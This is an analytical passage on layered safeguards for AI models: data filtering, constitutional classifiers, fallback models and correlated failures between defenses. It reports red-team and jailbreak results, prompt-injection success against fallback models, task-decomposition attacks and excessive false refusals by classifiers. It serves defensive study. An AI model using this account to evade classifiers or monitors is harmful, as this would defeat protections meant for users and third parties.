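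Several differences could explain why filtering achieved so much less here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. One is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering could not undo anything K3 had already learned.

The subject probably matters more. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific facts and procedures, which a model cannot easily work out if it was never trained on them. Hacking relies heavily on understanding how programs work, and so does programming. A developer could remove every document about security and still end up with a model that is good at hacking, unless it was willing to sell one that is worse at programming. If that is right, even filtering K3.1 Pro's data from the beginning would have had a limited effect.

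Moonshot's comparison is still worth copying. Moonshot trained a version with the material left in, which showed how much its filter had achieved, even though the result was disappointing. Many developers say they filter their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, the leading developers that had mentioned doing so by 2025 gave no precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

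### Documents and search

A model can also use information that was missing from its training data, such as a scientific paper that someone pastes into the prompt or that the model finds with a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues asked models 1,000 questions about biological threats, with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage, but models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering even then. None of the defenses held when attackers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

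This test is a limited measure of real danger because O'Brien and colleagues wrote the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them after reading the passage. It is much harder to tell whether a filtered model could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan, notice what the papers leave out and correct a user's mistakes, which is the help a criminal would most want. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can usually find it without the model.

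Those points are less reassuring for a model with strong general abilities than for a weak one, because a strong model could learn a lot from a textbook in its prompt. Filtering probably protects best when the missing knowledge is hard to find, and least when it is public but hard to understand.

For a hosted model, the same property can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave sensitive biology out of the model and keep it in a separate database that the model could search only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get full help, while an anonymous user would get a model without that information. The database would need its own access controls, and if those failed, untrusted users could reach the sensitive material too.

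### What an attacker still has to do

Filtering is the only one of these approaches that can stop refusal from being a single point of failure once the weights are public. Let R again be the failure or removal of refusal. Let m be the event that the model learned the dangerous knowledge despite the filter, t that someone trains it in later, and c that someone supplies it through documents or search. A harmful answer, H, then requires

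H = R · (m + t + c)

In an unfiltered model that has learned the subject, m is true, so the expression simplifies to H = R. A filter that works makes m false, so an attacker who removes refusal must also make t or c true.

The protection this gives depends on the subject. When the necessary documents are public and easy to follow, c takes almost no effort. The events are also not fully independent, since one round of fine-tuning could both remove refusal and teach the missing knowledge. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, m remained true for most of the hacking tasks in Moonshot's test, so refusal is still close to a single point of failure for hacking.

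Redundant refusal makes a model's refusals much harder to bypass through the prompt or by suppressing a direction in its activations, but it doesn't change what the model knows. It would be most useful in a hosted model, where users have no other way to bypass refusals. TAR and similar methods also leave the model's knowledge in place and try to make refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning. So far they have made this only slightly harder, sometimes with a severe loss of the model's abilities. A developer planning to publish a highly capable model should therefore decide before training what the model may learn, and assume that someone will remove its refusals soon after release.

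## How much rests on the classifiers around a hosted model?

Refusal training stops most blunt harmful requests. Skilled attackers usually get past it, and then nearly all the protection comes from the classifiers. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which offers one model under two names with different classifiers around it. Its tests also show that a classifier can shift risk onto the component that takes over after it blocks a request.

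### From a score to a block

A classifier scores a piece of text, usually by estimating how likely it is to be harmful. An output classifier can score the answer after it is complete or repeatedly while the model is writing. Scoring during writing lets users read the answer as it appears and lets the system stop it partway, but users keep whatever appeared before the stop.

The company picks a threshold and blocks every request that the classifier scores above it. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 500 harmless requests. At a lower one, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5,000. That is 500 more false alarms for each of the nine extra catches. Even at the high threshold, only 90 of the 590 blocked requests are harmful, because harmful requests are so rare.

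The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, h the harm that a block prevents, and c the cost of blocking a harmless request. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (c + h)

If a missed harm is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should block any request with more than one chance in a thousand of being harmful. In practice nobody knows precisely how bad either error is, so developers tend to set a limit on false alarms and catch as many harmful requests as they can within it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried many pairs of thresholds for an input and an output classifier. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks without exceeding limits on wrongly blocked conversations, such as a rise of half a percentage point on one set of ordinary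 chats.

After a block, the system can refuse, end the conversation or pass the request to a fallback model. A fallback lowers c, because a harmless user still gets an answer, which is a reason to block more readily. But it also lowers h, because a malicious user gets an answer too, though from a weaker model.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The "constitution" in the name is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category. Developers then translate, reword and disguise these in many ways, and train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real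 attacks.

Sharma and colleagues put prototype classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid people to try to break them, a practice called red teaming. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. The test used ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). No report answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Judged against the full detail, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports.

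One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a programming mistake in the software around it let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this mistake.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which no company could accept. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained classifiers that needed less compute and had a longer list of permitted content. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, these raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test with new kinds of attack, they cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. However, the impressive results against human attackers came from the prototype,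 and those participants never attacked the more practical classifiers.

The most useful result for finding single points of failure comes from a random tenth of the participants' prompts, which Sharma and colleagues ran against the model with different safeguards in place:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
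| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training prevented only about an eighth of the attempts that would have succeeded without safeguards, and the two classifiers prevented about 96% of the rest. The sample puts refusal training at a disadvantage because people who know they face safeguards seldom send the blunt requests that refusal handles best, but these are the people a company most needs to stop. The success rate was low even without safeguards because many participants changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them.

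### A cheaper system that reads both sides

One of the first classifiers read only requests and the other read only answers, so together they could miss answers that look harmless without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This made the system harder to beat but required 50% more compute.

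They then reduced the computation the classifiers need in two steps. First they added a small classifier that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to a larger one. Then they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a weighted sum of the main model's own activations. The main model computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on open models from Google, a probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier.

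In the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system combined the probe's and classifier's scores with nearly equal weight and blocked an exchange if the result was too high. The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

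| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. At the first design's rate, testers would have been expected to find between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak against the final system. Experts outside the program found some against the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

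The reduction in false refusals is also smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The saving comes at the price of some redundancy. In the 2025 design either classifier could block an exchange, so a harmful one got through only if both missed it. In the final design, the separate classifier never sees what the probe fails to escalate. Let P be such a failure and J a wrong verdict on an exchange that was escalated. The filters miss, M, if

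M = P + J

The probe is therefore a single point of failure inside the filtering system. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by setting its threshold low enough that it escalates about 110 times as much traffic as the system finally blocks.

J benefits from the mix of scores. The probe and the separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. But a probe and refusal both depend on the main model's internal representation of a request, so both could fail if the model doesn't represent a harmful request as harmful.

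### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and released the same model without the hacking safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities in order to train a rival. When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic later changed a separate safeguard, on the development of advanced AI, to fall back to an Opus model as well.

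Anthropic set the thresholds cautiously so it could release the model sooner. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they caught most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

The arrangement has changed little since. In Fable 5.1, released in September, a probe escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity, and a separate classifier then helps decide whether to block it, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In the current version, released in November, flagged hacking requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Companies that build on the model through its API have to set up this fallback themselves.

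Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's similar two-tier system from 2025. Its first tier is a fast classifier that only determines whether a text is about biology, whereas the researchers' own probe looks for attacks. Fable 5.1's hacking probe seems closer to OpenAI's approach because it also selects by subject. A subject is probably harder to disguise than an intention, but selecting by subject sends every legitimate biology question to the more compute-intensive check.

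OpenAI also appears to separate its models' hacking abilities from its general product. Anthropic's comparison table for Fable 5.2 lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber for hacking and GPT-6 Astra for most other skills.

### How testers fared against Fable

No one found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of paid attacks on Fable 5. Anthropic reported at the launch that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief first test. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single harmful requests about cyberattacks, even when they were combined with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

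The testing firm Trajectory Labs used about 6,500 requests over about 74 hours to try to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws with Fable 5.1. It never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 questions with both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful information on two questions, both from the second group. Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

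These tests are short compared with the time a criminal group could spend. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make developing one take enough time and resources that the company can notice an attack before anyone uses it widely.

### What false alarms cost

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the safeguards' interventions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards. The biology safeguards now trigger 85% less often on harmless basic biology and medical questions.

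Some of the first improvement comes from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the model may now look for software vulnerabilities but may not write attacks that exploit them. The system card limits this permission to source code. Searching compiled programs for flaws still triggers the fallback, because attackers do it more often than defenders. A classifier that has less to block will intervene less, even if it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

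It also matters whether a company counts requests or sessions. If each request has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a session of 100 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one. In a long programming test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that a fallback model handled under 1% of all turns, but at least one turn in 72% of the runs.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, although they are the same model. The gap is roughly two standard errors, so it is probably real. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post on the release, quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where earlier, less precise hacking safeguards intervened. The blogger objects that the benchmark covers fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs and includes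 no hacking. Anthropic lists those fields only as areas of emphasis, so a few tasks may involve security, but most of the interventions were probably mistakes.

A published score for Fable therefore measures the model, its classifiers and its fallback together. According to paddo, some users were convinced in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside tester found that the model had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

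### When the fallback model is the weak point

The fallback model matters even more when someone attacks the user. In a prompt injection against an agent, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page, file or email that the agent will read while working for somebody else. Anthropic had Fable 5.1 tested against such attacks with its usual classifiers and fallbacks on, but without the extra probes that look for injected instructions:

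| Test | Share handled by a fallback | Successful attacks on the fallback | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's general benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | About 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |

The 89% and the totals for web browsing follow from other figures Anthropic published. In both coding tests, every successful attack was on an answer from the fallback model. The blog post's summary wrongly extends this to all of Anthropic's attack tests. In the general benchmark, four of the five successful attacks were against Fable 5.1 itself, as were eight of the 29 in web browsing.

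Let f be the share of requests that go to the fallback, and let a₁ and a₂ be the attack success rates against the main model and the fallback. The overall rate is

(1 − f) × a₁ + f × a₂

With the stronger coding attacker, this is 0.36 × 0 + 0.64 × 0.89, or about 57%. If a₂ is higher than a₁, a stricter classifier raises f and makes the whole system easier to hijack. The classifier may still do its own job well, which is to stop users from getting help with hacking. A user getting that help and an outsider taking over a user's agent are separate top events, and the same classifier can make the first less likely and the second more likely.

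The zeros in the last column don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all these attacks on its own. The classifier sends some requests to the fallback, and the ones that stay with Fable 5.1 may be easier to handle. Gray Swan also trained its attacker against earlier Claude models, which may have made it better suited to attacking Opus 4.8. Anthropic could test Fable 5.1's own resistance by running the diverted requests on it with the classifiers off, but the published coding results don't include such a run.

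The extra probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 57% to 13%. In web browsing, combining those probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. Anthropic could also choose a more robust fallback model. The stronger coding attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only 19% of attempts when the model could reason first, though a model chosen for robustness may be worse at the user's task. Refusing outright instead of using a fallback would remove the problem, but every false alarm would then leave a user with no answer.

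The fallback also changes the risk of misuse. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. But the fallback models are also less capable of harm. In the earlier expression k × w, handing over a request lowers k, the share of harmful tasks the model can complete, and may raise w, the share it attempts. Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does, which is reassuring only to the extent that Opus 4.8 is itself safe to offer everyone.

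### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launching them. In a notice on the launch page, Anthropic apologized to customers but gave no reason. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the models' system card, dates the suspension to June 12 and attributes it to an export-control directive from the US government. The blogger paddo also calls it an export ban and says Fable 5 returned in July.

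An export control restricts who may receive a technology, so the order alone is not evidence that anyone had beaten the classifiers. It does show that restricting access is a separate safeguard that works only while the weights stay on the company's servers. This safeguard is also blunt, because the suspension took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for. A single order was enough to stop the system from being useful.

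### What would remain without the classifiers

Without the classifiers, the first remaining safeguard would be the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the classifiers off and no system prompt, and found that 94.67% of its answers to single harmful requests were harmless, across 16 subjects and seven languages. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat service raised this to 99.53%. Refusal was weaker when the model worked as an agent. The model refused 90.3% of malicious requests in the company's coding tool and 85.7% of harmful tasks that involved operating a computer.

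Let C be a miss by the classifiers and R a failure of refusal. A user gets a harmful answer, H, with Fable's full abilities only if

H = C · R

The classifiers are not strictly a single point of failure, because the model can also refuse, but how much protection refusal adds depends heavily on who is asking. For blunt requests without a system prompt, R is about 0.05, so refusal is a real second barrier. In the 2025 test with skilled participants, refusal training lowered the success rate only from 16% to 14%, which puts R near 0.9 and makes H almost as likely as C. Newer models may refuse disguised requests better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but until someone repeats that comparison on a current model, it is safer to treat the classifiers as close to a single point of failure against skilled attackers.

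For hacking requests to Mythos, vetting replaces the classifiers. If V stands for a vetting failure, such as approving the wrong organization or letting someone steal an approved account, the expression becomes V · R. Nobody can measure V by sending test prompts, and a dishonest applicant who is approved may look like any other customer for months.

Monitoring can catch some of what the other safeguards miss, but usually only after the model has answered. By default, Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It is also introducing a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects their privacy, but it could weaken the review if the customer doing it is also misusing the model.

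Some attacks succeed without any safeguard failing. Trajectory Labs produced four working attacks on known flaws by dividing the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. In each case, a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. The method took a lot of manual work, and Anthropic expects that weaker models alone could have produced comparable results. If a stronger model's contribution ever became essential, monitoring that connects requests over time would have the best chance of detecting it, but Anthropic can't see what the same person sends to another company's model.

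## How much protection do several layers add?

Adding layers usually lets fewer harmful requests through, but the gain is often much smaller than multiplying the layers' miss rates would suggest, because layers tend to miss the same requests. In a 2026 test of safeguards for AI agents, two AI judges together gave about as much protection as 1.3 independent layers, while one judge and a list of fixed rules gave about as much as two. In another study, where attackers adapted to the safeguards, most layers did little against the main attack. Extra layers also refuse more harmless requests, and these refusals can keep increasing after protection has stopped improving.

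### From two miss rates to one

Suppose one layer misses a share p₁ of harmful requests and another misses a share p₂. If they fail independently, a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the other, and the joint miss rate is

p₁ · p₂

Two layers that each miss 10% would then miss 1% together.

To allow for dependence, give each layer a score of 1 when it misses a request and 0 when it catches it. The covariance of the two scores is the difference between the true joint miss rate, P, and the rate under independence:

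covariance = P − p₁ · p₂

A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The correlation, φ, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Solving for P gives

P = p₁ · p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of cases, the probability that both miss the same case is P = 0.01 + 0.09φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses. When φ is 0, the joint miss rate is 1%, the product of the two individual rates. A φ of 0.1 nearly doubles it to 1.9%, and a φ of 1 raises it to 10%, so the second layer adds nothing.

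Correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are good than when they are poor. Two independent layers that each miss 1% would have a joint miss rate of one in ten thousand, and the same φ of 0.1 makes that rate about eleven times as high.

φ doesn't directly show how many layers a stack is worth. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. Let g be the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁ · p₂). If n independent layers each missed a share g, together they would miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to P and solving for n gives

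n = ln P / ln g

Yang calls n the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It is 2 for two independent layers and 1 for two equally good layers that always miss the same requests.

The measure overstates protection when one layer is much worse than the other. Suppose one layer misses 1% of harmful requests, the other misses 50%, and the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses. P is then 1% and g is about 7.1%, so n is about 1.7 even though the weaker layer adds no protection. Yang therefore reports each result alongside the lowest n that the separate miss rates allow.

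### Two judges, or a judge and fixed rules

Yang tested five safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Four were AI judges, language models that read a proposed action and decide whether to allow it. The fifth was a list of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. Yang tested the safeguards on 1,119 actions, 560 of which they should block.

Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560. The table compares that pair with a pair made up of the rules and one of the same judges:

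| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | φ | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (about 6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 | 2.1 |

For the two judges, the calculation is

φ = (0.0518 − 0.0110) / (0.105 × 0.895) ≈ 0.43

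n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

Of the 59 harmful actions that the first judge missed, the second judge caught 30 and the rules caught 52. The rules were slightly worse than the second judge when each was used alone, but much better as a backup to the first judge.

Other pairs showed the same pattern. Judges sometimes referred an action to a human reviewer instead of deciding, and Yang calculated every result twice, counting referrals once as catches and once as misses. With referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules paired with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other four were worth about 1.3 layers each.

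A judge's miss rate can depend heavily on how referrals are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human reviewers. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47, but 9.8% if nobody reviews them. A company that counts referrals as catches without employing enough reviewers will overestimate its protection.

The rules had some advantages in this test because Yang had also created them, tuned them on one of the three sets of test actions, and added more rules after failures on another. On the remaining set, which covered areas such as cloud services, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions. A layer with that miss rate only about halves what its partner misses, even if the two are fully independent. On risky code collected by another team, the rules and a judge were roughly midway between complete overlap and independence.

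Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges on the main test actions, but the data were too sparse to establish independence. More importantly, no attacker adapted to the layers, so the results provide little evidence of how hard it would be to find an action that both miss.

### Why accuracy does not predict what a layer adds

What matters about an extra layer is how much it catches of what the existing layers miss. The joint miss rate can also be written as

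P = p₁ × (share of layer 1's misses that layer 2 also misses)

For the second judge, that share was 29 of 59, or 49%, although it missed only 10.5% of harmful actions overall. For the rules, it was 7 of 59, or 12%, close to their overall miss rate of 13.4%. Testing each layer alone gives only the overall rates, so it cannot reveal this difference.

Yang found cases where improving one layer's score added nothing to the protection other layers already gave. With referrals counted as misses, an extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the extra rules caught no harmful action that a group of three judges had missed, and they mostly caught actions that every judge already recognized.

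A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions but still caught a few that the judges had missed. Yang tested each addition with all four possible groups of three judges and added up the new catches, so the same action could count more than once. The crude list added nine catches, a fourth judge added 22 and the full rule list added 86.

A developer who fixes a layer's easiest mistakes may therefore improve only that layer's test score. It would be more useful to collect the harmful cases that get past all the existing layers and choose the next layer based on how many of them it catches.

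### Why separately built parts fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method was supposed to make software extremely reliable, provided the versions failed on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile-defense system and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

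Six of the versions never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. At these failure rates, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Attending the same university doesn't explain the shared failures, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

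One of these faults shows how people can make the same mistake without copying each other. The program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes more effectively than common ones, which would leave a higher proportion of shared faults. The same could happen to AI safeguards if their developers all test them on the same public collections of attacks.

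In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They used five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the programs came from different coding systems.

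The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Ron and colleagues blame most of the shared failures on hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought theirs was not at fault. The circle mistake seems more like the students' slips in geometry than a misunderstanding of unclear instructions.

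Majority voting still helped by removing mistakes that only one program in a group made, though mistakes shared by a majority remained. Groups of three programs failed 131 times per million inputs on average, compared with 387 for single programs. But more than half of the 387 came from one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs could easily outvote it. The worst group of three failed 419 times, almost as many as the 429 for a single program at the 95th percentile.

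Results on a wider range of programming problems are similar. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if their failures had been independent. When one model wrote every program in the group, the figure fell below 30%.

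These percentages don't carry over directly to AI safeguards, because majority voting among three programs fails when two are wrong, while a stack of filters fails only when all of them miss. But programs and filters fail together for much the same reasons.

One reason is difficulty. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) explains a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let b(x) and t(x) be the chances that two layers miss a particular request x. Even if the layers decide independently on each request, their joint miss rate over all requests is

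P = average of b × average of t + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the requests that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that nine in ten harmful requests are easy, and each layer misses 5% of them. Each layer misses 60% of the remaining, hard requests. Overall, each layer misses

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 10.5%

which happens to match the judges in Yang's test. Together the layers miss

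0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.60² = 3.8%

This is more than three times the 1.1% that multiplying the overall rates gives, even though the layers share no flaw. Some of the overlap between Yang's judges probably has this cause. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts referrals.

Layers can also fail together because even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text. Ghanem argues that they therefore learn similar standards for what is normal, so a second model may miss the same pattern as the first. Fixed rules and other conventional software don't learn from that text, so they can provide independent checks for the kinds of fault they cover. Their main weakness is that they miss faults outside that coverage, as the 52.9% miss rate of Yang's rules showed.

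Misses shared by all layers limit how much protection more layers can add. Suppose every layer misses the same 1% of harmful requests and independently misses 10% of the rest. One layer misses 10.9%, two together miss 2.0%, three miss 1.1%, and a hundred would still miss 1%. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for controlling generative AI, derives a general bound of this kind, under which adding layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the share of misses with a common cause.

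### Seven layers against attackers who adapt

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven layers against automated attacks that used knowledge of each safeguard to adjust to it. The layers were a guard model, two probes, two filters for odd-looking text, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that runs altered copies of a request and follows the majority of the responses. These protected Vicuna 7B, a small open model from 2023. The paper then repeated the tests with a Llama 2 model of the same size and age.

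They point out that the question of whether two layers fail together can refer to three different quantities:

- **Shared vulnerability** is whether the same harmful requests succeed when the attacker can prepare a different text for each layer.
- **Shared failure** is whether both layers miss the same text. The formula with φ applies to this quantity.
- **Remaining risk** is how often attacks on the complete stack succeed, which is what a company most needs to know.

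None of these can replace the others. For example, an attacker may find one text that gets a request past the first layer and another that gets the same request past the second, but no text that gets it past both.

Testing for shared vulnerability also requires a control, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, so layers can fail on the same requests without sharing a flaw. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended model several times with 100 harmful requests. The results of two such runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none was clearly above the control. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the average association. These results don't establish that the combination of safeguards caused the overlap, or that the layers are independent.

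The highest correlation between two layers' failures was 1, for a text filter and a probe. Neither blocked any of the 800 attack texts in that test, so both passed on whatever the model answered. Four of the seven layers left the answers to nearly all of these texts unchanged. A correlation can therefore be high because neither layer blocks much, or low because one of them blocks almost everything, as the guard model did.

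The table shows the success rates of two attacks on Vicuna when it had one layer at a time. One attack was a large automated search. The other had a language model rewrite the requests and used about a thirtieth as many tries.

| Layer | Large search | AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Majority over altered copies | 65% | 19% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% |
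| Probe in the middle of the model | 73% | 21% |
| Probe early in the model | 75% | 21% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% |

The guard model was the only layer that made a big difference against the large search. The AI attacker got past it about six times as often as the search did, with far fewer tries. Its success rate was 19%, not clearly lower than its 22% without any safeguard. The system prompt had no effect on the large search but cut the AI attacker's success by about two-thirds. A company that tested only against the large search would have kept the guard model and probably dropped the system prompt.

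This is a good argument for having several layers, even when most of them seem useless in a particular test. The filter for improbable text is another example, since it blocked every request containing a string of apparently meaningless text but none of the requests written in fluent prose.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the large search against complete stacks. All seven layers together held attack success to 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. When they removed the guard model and attacked the other six layers, success rose to 57%, so the guard model was close to a single point of failure against this attack.

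Together, the six remaining layers did better than the best single layer, which allowed 65% of attempts to succeed. They did worse than the separate tests suggested, since only 47% of attempts had involved requests that got past each layer individually. Multiplying the six attack success rates would have given an even lower estimate of 14%. That calculation is wrong even if the layers are independent, because each rate already reflects the attempts that fail against the undefended model, so multiplying counts those failures six times. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of layers, and none did better than its stronger layer alone.

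Llama 2 was much harder to attack. The large search succeeded in about 15% of attempts without safeguards and in none of 300 attempts against all seven layers. Without the guard model, it succeeded in 6% of attempts, compared with the 1% predicted from the separate tests. The predictions were too low for both models, but both are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the leading hosted systems.

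McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, report that an attack designed for layered defenses succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 0% for ordinary attacks. They advise defenders to test the complete stack against such attacks and to keep the models they use as filters separate from publicly available ones. They also recommend giving the same kind of response, after the same delay, whichever layer blocks a request, because the 71% success rate depends on attackers knowing which layer stopped them.

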